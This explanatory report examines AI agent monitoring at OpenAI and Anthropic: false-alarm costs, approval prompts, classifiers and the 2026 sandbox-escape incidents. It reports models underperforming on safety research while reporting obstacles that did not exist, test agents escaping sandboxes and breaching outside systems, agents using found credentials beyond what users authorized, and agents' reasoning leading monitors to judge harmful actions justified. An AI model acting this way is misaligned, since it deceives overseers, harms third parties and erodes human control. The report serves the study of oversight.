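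For sensitive work, which includes internal Codex use, evaluations and reinforcement learning runs, layer 3 compares the transcript with network logs, other system records and information from past incidents. A network log can show a connection that the transcript leaves out or describes wrongly. The company has to store these records and use more computing power to search them, but the people on call get fewer false alarms because the security investigator uses this evidence to decide whether to alert anyone. On the alignment side, reviewers compare reports from many cases to find recurring patterns. Where a workload has no layer 3, the layer 2 security investigator can alert people directly.

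### Which alerts can wake someone

When paging is on, the system sends high-priority alerts to whoever is on call, and they typically reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes. Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent the company from paging people around the clock for every workload. OpenAI pages people at any hour only for frontier training. It pages them during working hours for other workloads, except internal Codex traffic, for which it has turned paging off.

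People will accept far fewer false alarms from a pager outside working hours than in a daytime review queue, so a monitor that is accurate enough for the queue can still raise far too many false alarms for the pager. Suppose the person on call will put up with two false pages a week outside working hours. Those hours make up 128 of the week's 168, so if alerts arrive at a steady rate, the system can produce only about 2.6 false pages a week in total. At a million transcripts a week, that is fewer than three per million. The team of five in the earlier example could do 1,200 audits a week, more than 400 times the number of false pages allowed.

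OpenAI has people on call around the clock for the workloads where it expects an incident to do the most damage. During a training run in September, a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. If a workload pages people only in working hours, an equally good alert on a Friday evening could wait until Monday morning.

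If alerts page people only in working hours, they could be read too late. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new monitors, the monitors raised an alert more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face's systems. The incident began in internal evaluations, which seem to be in the group that pages people only in working hours. An alert raised on a Friday evening could therefore go unread for the whole 30 hours.

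The system can already pause some workloads automatically after a critical alert, and OpenAI is working on a rule that would pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. The rule would add protection when nobody is on duty, but it would also make false alarms more expensive. A false alarm at 3 a.m. would stop the work from 3:30 until someone arrived at 9, and one at 5 p.m. on a Friday would stop it for more than 63 hours. Because each false alarm would leave expensive computers idle, OpenAI would have a direct financial reason to pay for night staff or a more precise monitor.

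For now, most of the monitoring runs alongside the agents' work without delaying it. When a sample sets off a monitor during training, OpenAI keeps the sample and leaves the model's reward unchanged, because a model that loses reward when its reasoning reveals misconduct may learn to hide the misconduct. This policy also prevents false alarms from distorting the training, which is another reason OpenAI can use low thresholds in the early layers.

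### Growth in agent use and the case for automated reviewers

Agent use at OpenAI is growing much faster than any team of reviewers could. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at customer prices, up 62% from September. If the number of transcripts grew at the same rate, the highest false-positive rate a fixed staff could handle would have fallen by 38% in one month.

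The time OpenAI's researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, or about 7% a month, through hiring and transfers from other work. Much of that time went to work other than reading transcripts, and spending is only a rough guide to the number of transcripts. But the gap between 7% and 62% is so wide that hiring could not have kept the share of transcripts read by people constant, so OpenAI could keep covering nearly all of them only by having models read them.

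People still notice problems that the monitors miss. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI as saying that its researchers found Astra doing poor work on safety and alignment research. The model added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. In most of these sessions, its reasoning showed no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors didn't flag the behavior as misalignment.

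OpenAI then gave Astra matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as work to improve capabilities. Astra met about 10% of the hidden scoring criteria on the supposed safety tasks and about 16% on the others. Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model found the tasks dubious and didn't want to refuse openly.

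A larger audit budget might not have caught this either. A single transcript of this kind looks like ordinary, mediocre work, and a reviewer with ten minutes would probably pass it. The researchers noticed the problem because they were using the model on their own projects and knew what good work looked like. The comparison across many tasks then confirmed it. As agents take over more of that work, fewer people will see it this closely, and coverage and audit figures won't reflect that loss.

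### The strongest model as monitor

Since models do nearly all the reading, OpenAI's choice of monitor probably matters more than a few extra reviewers would. The company has mostly used its strongest models for monitoring. In its tests, monitors running on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those on the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, although part of the advantage came from monitoring instructions that OpenAI had optimized for Sol. Diario TI notes that the company gave no numerical detection rates, so it is hard to say how much recall a cheaper monitor would lose.

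If a model began to scheme, a monitor built from the same model might not report it. OpenAI responded to this concern in March by saying that the misbehavior it sees comes mainly from an excessive drive to finish the task at hand. That drive would give a monitor no obvious reason to cover for an agent, since the monitor's task is to find problems. The company also said that it checks every transcript several times with different monitors, including older models, and that it needs to watch for collusion and measure it.

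This is a reasonable answer for the misbehavior that OpenAI has seen. But much of the evidence about agents' motives comes from transcripts that the monitors flagged, so we can learn little from it about motives that the monitors don't recognize.

Two models can also share a fault without colluding. If Williams's explanation of the Astra case is right, a monitor with the same doubts about safety research could judge the agent's half-hearted work reasonable.

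Monitoring with a different model doesn't completely solve this. Anthropic's monitors run on weaker models than the ones they watch, according to a comparison of three developers by Diario TI (2026). In one incident with Anthropic's Mythos 5, METR found that the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could see the agent's reasoning and about 50% when it could not. The reasoning apparently made the actions look justified. Reasoning often helps a monitor, but this single incident suggests that an agent's explanation can mislead a monitor even when the monitor is not a copy of the agent. OpenAI also says that recent models, including Astra, have more control over what their reasoning reveals.

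How much a second monitor helps depends on whether it misses the same things as the first. Suppose the main monitor has 80% recall. A copy that makes the same mistakes adds nothing. A different monitor with 80% recall that misses 60% of what the first one misses raises the combined recall to 88%. A weaker monitor with 60% recall raises it to 92% if its misses are independent of the first one's. In this example, the weaker monitor is the better addition, even though it would be the worse choice if OpenAI could run only one.

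The second monitor adds false alarms. If each monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts, and they rarely flag the same ones, together they flag nearly 2%. If people read every flag, this nearly doubles the time they spend on false alarms. In OpenAI's system, the extra flags go first to an investigating agent, so the company can add a monitor by using more computing power rather than more human review, as long as the later layers filter out the false alarms and keep the real problems.

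Outside researchers doubt that developers can resolve these questions alone. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) want independent evaluators to work inside the developer and run separate tests of whether its monitors cover all internal use, whether they would detect a rogue agent, and whether they can be trusted. They have announced a first pilot with OpenAI. To test for faults that OpenAI's models share, the evaluators would need examples of misbehavior that those models did not help write or select, because the models may omit misbehavior they fail to recognize.

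## False alarms that fall on users: approval prompts and automatic blocking

In the internal systems at Anthropic and OpenAI, a false alarm uses computing power or a specialist's time. When a coding tool asks its user to approve each command, the user does the checking instead. Until August 2026, Claude Code's default was to stop before running commands or changing files and wait for the user to click "approve".

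If a developer gets 100 approval prompts a day and spends five seconds on each, checking them takes a little over eight minutes. For 1,000 developers, that adds up to about 139 hours a day, or about 17 eight-hour working days. None of those hours appear in a monitoring budget, so they affect the company that makes the tool only if annoyed users leave or switch the prompts off.

### How users handle the prompts

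Anthropic reported in February 2026 that this kind of review was weak among its own staff. It thought this was probably because almost nothing they reviewed was malicious, so they had little cause for caution. Employees often skimmed the commands, but most had set the tool to approve code changes and simple commands automatically.

Customers behave similarly. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the prompts they see. By June, about 48% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let the agent run almost any command without asking, and that share was growing by about a percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts turned off completely.

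An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that users are careless, because someone who reads each command attentively will also approve nearly all of them if nearly all are harmless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but a user can reject a plan just because they want a different design. Measuring how well people check commands requires showing them some that are known to be dangerous.

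Anthropic tested 1,053 paid professional testers as they worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so developers protecting a project they care about might do better. But developers might also do worse, because the testers knew someone was evaluating them, and a working developer can go for weeks without seeing a dangerous command. The decline over the session could come from boredom, haste or the lack of any earlier danger, and this design doesn't separate these causes.

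### Why people miss rare problems

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) measured how a target's rarity affects people's ability to find it. They asked observers to look for tools among semi-transparent objects on a noisy background, a task much like looking for a knife in an X-ray image of a suitcase. The observers missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. They almost never reported a tool that wasn't there.

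Training doesn't remove the effect, as Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*.

One explanation is that people give up sooner when they rarely find anything. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a letter T among L shapes, with a T in 10% of the images. When the researchers added 50 images in which a T was much more common and told the students the right answer after each one, the students found more Ts in the ordinary images and spent about 0.2 seconds longer before deciding that an image had none.

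A coding tool could plant fake dangerous commands in the same way, as Anthropic's experiment did once per session, but the fakes would add to the interruptions. Becker and colleagues also found that planted targets helped only with real targets that resembled them, so users might learn to spot the fakes and little else. Making users wait before they can click "approve" probably wouldn't solve the problem either, because forced waits have not eliminated the effect in visual search.

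The command in an approval prompt is in plain view, unlike a target in a cluttered image, and the difficulty is working out what the command would do. Wolfe's miss rates therefore don't transfer directly, although the direction of the effect probably does.

Security analysts work more like the user does, because they judge one alert at a time. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, covers four years of alerts at an American supercomputing center with a nine-person security team. The network monitoring raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% of them related to successful attacks. Even at the lower figure, nine people splitting the alerts over an eight-hour day would have about 11 seconds for each.

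Nobody can read alerts at that pace, but it is harder to show how much false alarms damage the judgment of people who do read them. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, tested this on 51 people, mostly recruited from computing courses and an IT security office. Each person judged 50 simulated alarms about suspicious logins, of which 50% were false in one group and 86% in the other.

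People in the second group took about 37% longer per alarm on average, 21.4 seconds against 15.6. The median share of their escalations that were correct was 33%, against 80% in the first group. Most of that gap follows from the mix of true and false alarms. If someone escalates 80% of true alarms and 20% of false ones, 80% of their escalations will be correct when the two are equally common, but only about 39% will be when there are seven true alarms and 43 false ones. Overall, the two groups judged about the same share of alarms correctly.

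The experiment found no significant difference in the share of true alarms that people caught. This is weak evidence that false alarms do no harm, because each person in the second group saw only seven true alarms and worked for less than an hour. Layman and Roden mention an earlier study of phishing emails that did find a decline, but only when 99% of the emails were harmless. The share of approval prompts that are for harmless actions is probably at least that high.

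If a noisier monitor makes every audit take 37% longer, a team that could do 1,200 audits a week can do only about 875, while also having more flags to read.

### Automated approval in Claude Code

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Anthropic's response to careless approval, a setting in which a classifier makes most of the decisions instead of the user. The classifier is a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked. At the time, users were accepting 93% of prompts.

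The tool lets the agent read files, search, and edit code within the project without a check, since the user can undo those edits. Most other actions go to the classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive justification can't affect its decision.

A fast stage gives a yes-or-no verdict without any reasoning and leans toward blocking. If it would block the action, a slower stage looks at the same material again and reasons in writing before deciding. Anthropic tested this on three sets of actions:

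| | Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real ones | Missed, out of 52 real cases of overreach | Missed, out of 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower stage cuts false alarms from about 850 to about 40 in 10,000, but it also lets more of the dangerous actions through. In the cases of overreach, the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorized, for example by using a credential it happened to find. The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

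In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. A user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Security analysts have a similar problem. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) distinguishes false alarms from "benign triggers", alerts that correctly identify a suspicious event that has a legitimate explanation. At the supercomputing center, Yang and colleagues classified 49% of the alerts as benign triggers. A better detector of dangerous commands would not remove such alarms, because whether deleting a branch is a problem depends on what the user wanted, which the classifier has to infer.

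A stricter check could be less safe overall if users respond by switching it off. Without the slower stage, auto mode would catch 93.4% of the real overreach but block one harmless action in 12. If more than about 11% of users then switched it off, and their agents were as likely to overreach as anyone else's, the share caught across all users would fall below the 83% that the two stages catch together. It is plausible that 11% would do so, since a quarter of sessions already began with the prompts off.

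Anthropic also made each false alarm less disruptive. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task, so a false alarm usually leads to one more attempt by the agent. The user hears about it only if the agent asks for permission or is blocked three times in a row or 20 times in a session.

Anthropic had improved the classifier by August and ran it on the same dangerous commands it had shown to the 1,053 testers. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. If they had reviewed every command in addition to auto mode, the combined share blocked would have been 943 out of 1,053, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than with auto mode alone.

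Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The figures also don't measure how often harm occurred in unflagged sessions.

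Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. It also has commercial reasons for the change. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

At Gusto, a business software company, about 10% of sessions included a block. False alarms alone could produce that rate. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and its mistakes are independent, a session in which it checks only 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one false block. Vorwerck takes Gusto's figure as evidence that the classifier is useful, but to interpret it, Gusto would need to know how many of the blocks its engineers agreed with.

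Some customers keep manual approval for a few kinds of work. A Gusto engineer checks every command by hand when the agent touches live infrastructure, and an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, does so when the agent's messages will go to colleagues. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems. People who approve commands only in these situations see fewer prompts, and a larger share of those prompts matter, so they may read them more carefully than someone who clicks through hundreds a day.

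### Classifiers that refuse requests

Auto mode checks what an agent does on the user's behalf. Anthropic also uses classifiers to block requests from customers who might be trying to misuse its models, such as to make biological weapons. When a classifier raises a false alarm, someone with an innocent question gets no answer.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced a system of classifiers that block content according to a set of written rules, or constitution. The first version raised the refusal rate on customers' traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in that test. It also needed 23.7% more computing power, which would be a lot to add to every conversation in order to stop a few. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes the successor system, acknowledges that these drawbacks made the original hard to deploy.

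Like OpenAI's internal monitoring, the successor to Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers saves computing power by running a lightweight probe first and a stronger classifier only on suspicious exchanges. *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to computation. It refuses 0.05% of real traffic, and Anthropic says it protects better than the earlier version.

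Out of a million harmless requests, the first version would have refused about 3,800 more than the model did by itself, while a rate of 0.05% means about 500. *Constitutional Classifiers++* also reports a 40-fold reduction in computation compared with a single large classifier that reads every exchange. Compared with the 2025 system, the reduction is closer to 24-fold.

OpenAI runs extra checks on some requests about biology and cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a check can delay an answer or lead the company to withhold it, and a notice about a check doesn't mean OpenAI has found a violation. A delay is a milder false alarm than a refusal, because a customer with a harmless question may still get the answer.

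### OpenAI's monitoring of customers' agents

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that watches for customers' agents that misread their instructions. The system reviews an agent's reasoning and actions when the agent transfers or opens sensitive data or makes destructive changes, and it can stop the conversation if something looks wrong. OpenAI warns that the system may miss problems or flag legitimate work, and advises customers to keep their own safeguards, including human approval for important actions.

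The review runs alongside the agent's work, so the agent may have finished a harmful action before the system stops it. Stopping the agent doesn't undo its changes, so a false alarm can leave a legitimate task half done, with only some files changed, and the customer has to work out where it stopped. Coverage also depends on how the customer's software connects to the model, and for some connections OpenAI sends an alert without stopping the agent.

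Whether a user can resume a stopped chat depends on the product. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains that ChatGPT and Codex users can often read the findings, compare them with what they wanted and let the agent continue. The chat ends permanently when OpenAI can't provide a detailed explanation, as on mobile devices or for customers whose data it doesn't keep. Businesses that access the model through their own software also can't resume a stopped conversation.

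Asking the user to judge the flag makes sense, since the question is whether the agent followed that user's instructions. It also saves OpenAI from paying a reviewer. But if most pauses turn out to be false alarms, users will learn to click "continue" as readily as they used to click "approve". OpenAI gives no false-positive rate for this system, so it is hard to judge how soon that might happen.

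### Who pays for a false alarm

The same false alarm from a monitor can waste a few seconds or a day's work, depending on who has to deal with it and whether the agent must stop in the meantime.

| Check | Who deals with a false alarm | Usual cost | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts in Claude Code | The user | A few seconds of attention | Users approve 93–97% of prompts |
| Auto mode | The agent, occasionally the user | Another attempt | 0.4% of harmless actions blocked |
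| Constitutional Classifiers++ | The customer | A missing answer | 0.05% of traffic refused |
| OpenAI's monitoring of customers' agents | The customer | A stopped task | None given |
| Anthropic's internal monitors in April | A researcher, if the flag gets past the filters | Part of an audit | About 1% of outputs flagged |

The share of internal traffic that Anthropic's monitors flag is roughly 20 times the share of customer traffic that its newer classifiers refuse. The units and the harms differ, but the gap is easy to understand because a flag from an internal monitor doesn't interrupt the employee whose agent triggered it, while customers notice a refusal immediately. If Anthropic refused 1% of customers' requests, it would refuse 10,000 in every million.

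Customers can also leave, while employees use the tools and accept the monitoring that their employer chooses. A company that blocks too much of its customers' legitimate work loses revenue and can see the loss in complaints and cancellations. When it raises too many flags on its own staff's agents, it mainly ends up with a longer review queue or a stricter filter. The company therefore has a stronger incentive to reduce false alarms for customers than for reviewers.

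AI developers also have a safety reason to accept more false alarms internally. An agent inside a developer may be able to interfere with the training of later models, whereas a customer's coding agent mostly endangers that customer's own files. This argument doesn't apply when a customer might use a model to make a biological weapon, because the possible victims are third parties who have no say in how many misses the company accepts to keep refusals low.

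Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, object that companies currently choose what to monitor based on engineering budgets rather than risk. They want companies to monitor an agent that checks loan applications much more heavily than one that summarizes meetings. The same reasoning applies to interruptions. A bank might accept ten false stops a week on an agent that can move money, but a single threshold for all customers has to be loose enough that it rarely interrupts people who only want their meeting notes.

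## How the 2026 incidents changed what developers spent on monitoring

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Both companies already had monitors that could have caught at least some of these break-ins, but used them mainly on other work. Over the rest of the year both expanded their monitoring and delayed some training, while competing for many of the same customers.

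### Cybersecurity tests with little or no monitoring

A cybersecurity test gives a model a practice target to break into. To learn how dangerous the model could be, developers run it without some of the safeguards in customers' versions. They put it in a *sandbox*, a computing environment that should be sealed off from everything else.

In July, agents in one of OpenAI's tests escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to tasks they couldn't solve. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it already had monitors on many frontier training runs and most internal coding agents, but that these "did not run on the evaluations in this incident."

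According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest workloads because they combined capable models with tools and sensitive systems. A test in a sealed sandbox presumably looked safer, but leaving it unmonitored meant relying heavily on the sandbox.

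Leaving some safeguards off made sense because a test with them on would show less about what the model can do at its worst. OpenAI later found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. But a monitor that only reads what the agents do doesn't change the test result, so leaving it off mostly saved computing power.

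Anthropic's four incidents occurred over seven test runs of about 10 to 34 hours each. One outside partner had built all the tests, and a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it ran automated checks on only a sample of transcripts afterward. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the incidents occurred in traffic that the monitors sampled at a rate of 0.2%.

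In one of the runs, the attack on a real company made up about 150 of roughly 2,000 actions. If the monitors sampled each action independently at 0.2%, they had about a 26% chance of checking at least one of them. Anthropic later found that its offline monitor would have flagged about half of the actions in this attack, which lowers the chance of at least one flag to about 14%. The flagged transcript would then have had to pass the filter to be among the roughly 50 that people read each week. If the same monitor had checked every action, it would have raised about 75 flags.

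Anthropic doesn't use its other safeguards, such as its cybersecurity classifiers and Claude Code's auto mode, in these tests, partly because they would raise too many false alarms. When it ran the classifiers on the incident transcripts, each one flagged more than 40% of the model's turns, including many from before the model had reached the internet. The classifiers were working correctly, since they detect hacking and the model's assignment was to hack.

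After the incidents, Anthropic built a narrower classifier that checks whether the model is trying to escape the test environment or has unexpectedly reached the internet. Because ordinary hacking inside the exercise shouldn't set it off, Anthropic lets it block the action, end the task and alert a person. Anthropic reports that it reliably catches the behavior seen in the incidents. Had such a classifier existed earlier, it could have made monitoring the tests affordable.

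### Warnings that did not stop OpenAI's tests

OpenAI had some warnings even without its behavior monitors. One of its teams saw agents reaching the internet in late May, more than six weeks before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on June 27, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that the alert did not stop the test.

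In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the affected service and let the tests resume. The people leading the response did not understand the significance of what another team had seen in May. Within days of the restart, agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers. The alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came on July 19, eight days after the agents began running code there and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion.

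More monitoring might not have helped if people had handled its alerts the same way. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. Unlike wider monitoring, such rules need very little computing power.

Anthropic began looking for similar incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure. It started reviewing transcripts on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and had identified three incidents by the next day. In a letter to the company, US congressman Greg Casar (2026) noted that the earliest of these had gone undetected for about three months. He wrote that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, which dated from January and had gone undetected for about seven months.

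Anthropic had told Casar that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the three incidents. Casar objected that no outsider could check this without the logs. In September, Anthropic published one of the transcripts and more detailed tests. According to the tests, its cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked all three incidents, and auto mode would have blocked two. This supports Anthropic's claim about its public models, but it also means the company already had safeguards that could have stopped the attacks.

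### Eleven months without filters or records of flags

Anthropic also found that its filters against biological misuse had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the recording of flags, so the flag records would have been empty whether or not anyone had misused the models.

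This gap looks like a mistake because it prevented so few refusals. At the rate Anthropic's newer classifiers refuse customer traffic, the contractors would have had about 66,500 refusals in eleven months, or slightly more than one each. The true number would have been higher because some contractors were deliberately testing the models' safeguards, but Anthropic could reasonably have exempted those people, a much smaller group, instead of turning the filters off for everyone.

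To check for misuse afterward, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate safety testing, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 from the safety tests. At ten minutes per transcript, this review of eleven months of traffic would take about 15 hours.

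They found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. This depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed, since staff read only the transcripts it flagged. Anthropic also raised its February assessment of the risk from its models' help with such weapons from "very low" to "low," because that assessment had not considered the contractor platforms. It now thinks other gaps of this kind are more likely to exist.

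### The cost of looking back

Anthropic's first search for test incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. To save time, the company had an AI agent choose which transcripts to include, and the agent missed some, including the one containing the fourth incident. Staff discovered the omission in August while collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR.

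Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Reading the 9.2 million transcripts at five minutes each would take a person about 767,000 hours, or 383 working years of 2,000 hours. Reading all 481 million would take about 20,000 working years. Only seven of the 9.2 million were from the known incident runs, so someone reading them in random order would find one about every 55 working years. Five minutes is optimistic for runs that lasted 10 hours or more. At an hour each, the 9.2 million would take 4,600 working years.

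If a reviewer costs $150,000 a year, spending five minutes on a transcript costs $6.25, and 383 years of reading cost about $57 million. A model saves money if it can check a transcript for less than $6.25, though people would still have to read whatever the second scan flagged. If that scan wrongly flagged one transcript in a thousand, one person could read the 9,200 false alarms in under five months.

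Monitoring a sample of agent activity is much cheaper than monitoring all of it if nobody ever needs to check the rest. Otherwise, the company has to pay for most of the skipped reading later, when it can no longer prevent the harm, and it can do that reading only if it kept the records. In one incident, unmonitored agents deleted many jobs from Anthropic's computing clusters. The company believes an agent intended to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this because there is no monitoring record.

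A search after the fact is also easier than live monitoring because investigators know what they are looking for. OpenAI used what it learned from the Hugging Face investigation to improve its monitor's recall for the same kinds of behavior. Its successful replay of the incident therefore shows that the new monitors could catch a repeat, but it is weaker evidence that they would catch the next incident, which may look different.

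### What the companies paid

OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also moved staff to security, safety and alignment. OpenAI says the work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research."

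The clearest figure is OpenAI's August estimate that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. If the total supply were fixed, that would reduce the monitored work by about 17%. Anthropic's first customer classifiers had a similar overhead. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had moved "a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems, as quoted by thezvi.

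This 20% overhead is large, but it is small compared with the growth in AI use. At October's pace, OpenAI researchers' use would grow by more than 20% in less than two weeks.

In August OpenAI also slowed development of its Astra model. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities and paused internal activities that did not meet its stricter security requirements. OpenAI said Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. In September, after a model in training reached the internet, OpenAI again paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models, according to Diario TI. Reuters reported that month that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests.

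Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and kept higher-risk training environments on hold for several weeks. Some environments stayed on hold longer, until staff could review them by hand. Anthropic also gave METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation of at least eight weeks.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei announced a longer delay on November 30. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the main purpose was to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, the numbers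 that make up a trained model. He says that no incident prompted the delay.

| 2026 | Company | What it gave up or delayed | What prompted this |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Three days of training on Mythos Preview | Signs of cheating in training |
| April to early summer | Anthropic | Other work by about 150 product engineers; most new product features | Growing exposure to attacks |
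| By July 20 | OpenAI | Internal access to a long-running model | Unwanted actions by the model |
| July and August | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning; its largest planned run | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities |
| July and August | Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests; several weeks of higher-risk training | Its own incidents and OpenAI's |
| September | OpenAI | More reinforcement learning; a planned model release | A model reaching the internet; alignment tests |
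| November | Anthropic | At least six weeks before its next pretraining run | No incident, according to Amodei |

### Does competition erode this spending?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes developers as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. Computing power that a developer uses for monitoring could go toward a better model, and a rival may gain ground during a pause. If nothing else mattered, competition would push developers to spend less on monitoring.

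Anthropic's public commitments fit this account. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. In June, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, it said a pause would hold only if the leading developers took part and credibly showed that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine he didn't think this was a genuine call to slow down.

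Commercial pressure also affected how Anthropic trained Mythos 5, the model in the most serious of the company's incidents. Anthropic compared two versions, one of which was trained with exercises that rewarded it for stopping when a legitimate obstacle made a task impossible. The second version's training omitted these exercises and also discouraged unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the normal variation between runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it because it expected customers to agree.

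In a later simulation of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with about a third for two newer models. Anthropic had left out the exercises partly because of customers' preferences, and partly because it doubted the exercises' quality and had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. It now considers leaving them out a mistake and says it won't accept this kind of compromise in more powerful models.

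In November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The signers accuse the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cite the February decision. By November 24 they had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

Amodei's essay appeared six days later. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports Amodei's view that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. thezvi agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but objects that by racing it also encourages others to race.

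techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* is more skeptical. It points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in an October filing for investors, which listed it among the business risks, and that the company kept releasing products. The article accepts that the delay probably happened, since a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. But outsiders saw neither the original start date nor the work that has to be finished before training begins.

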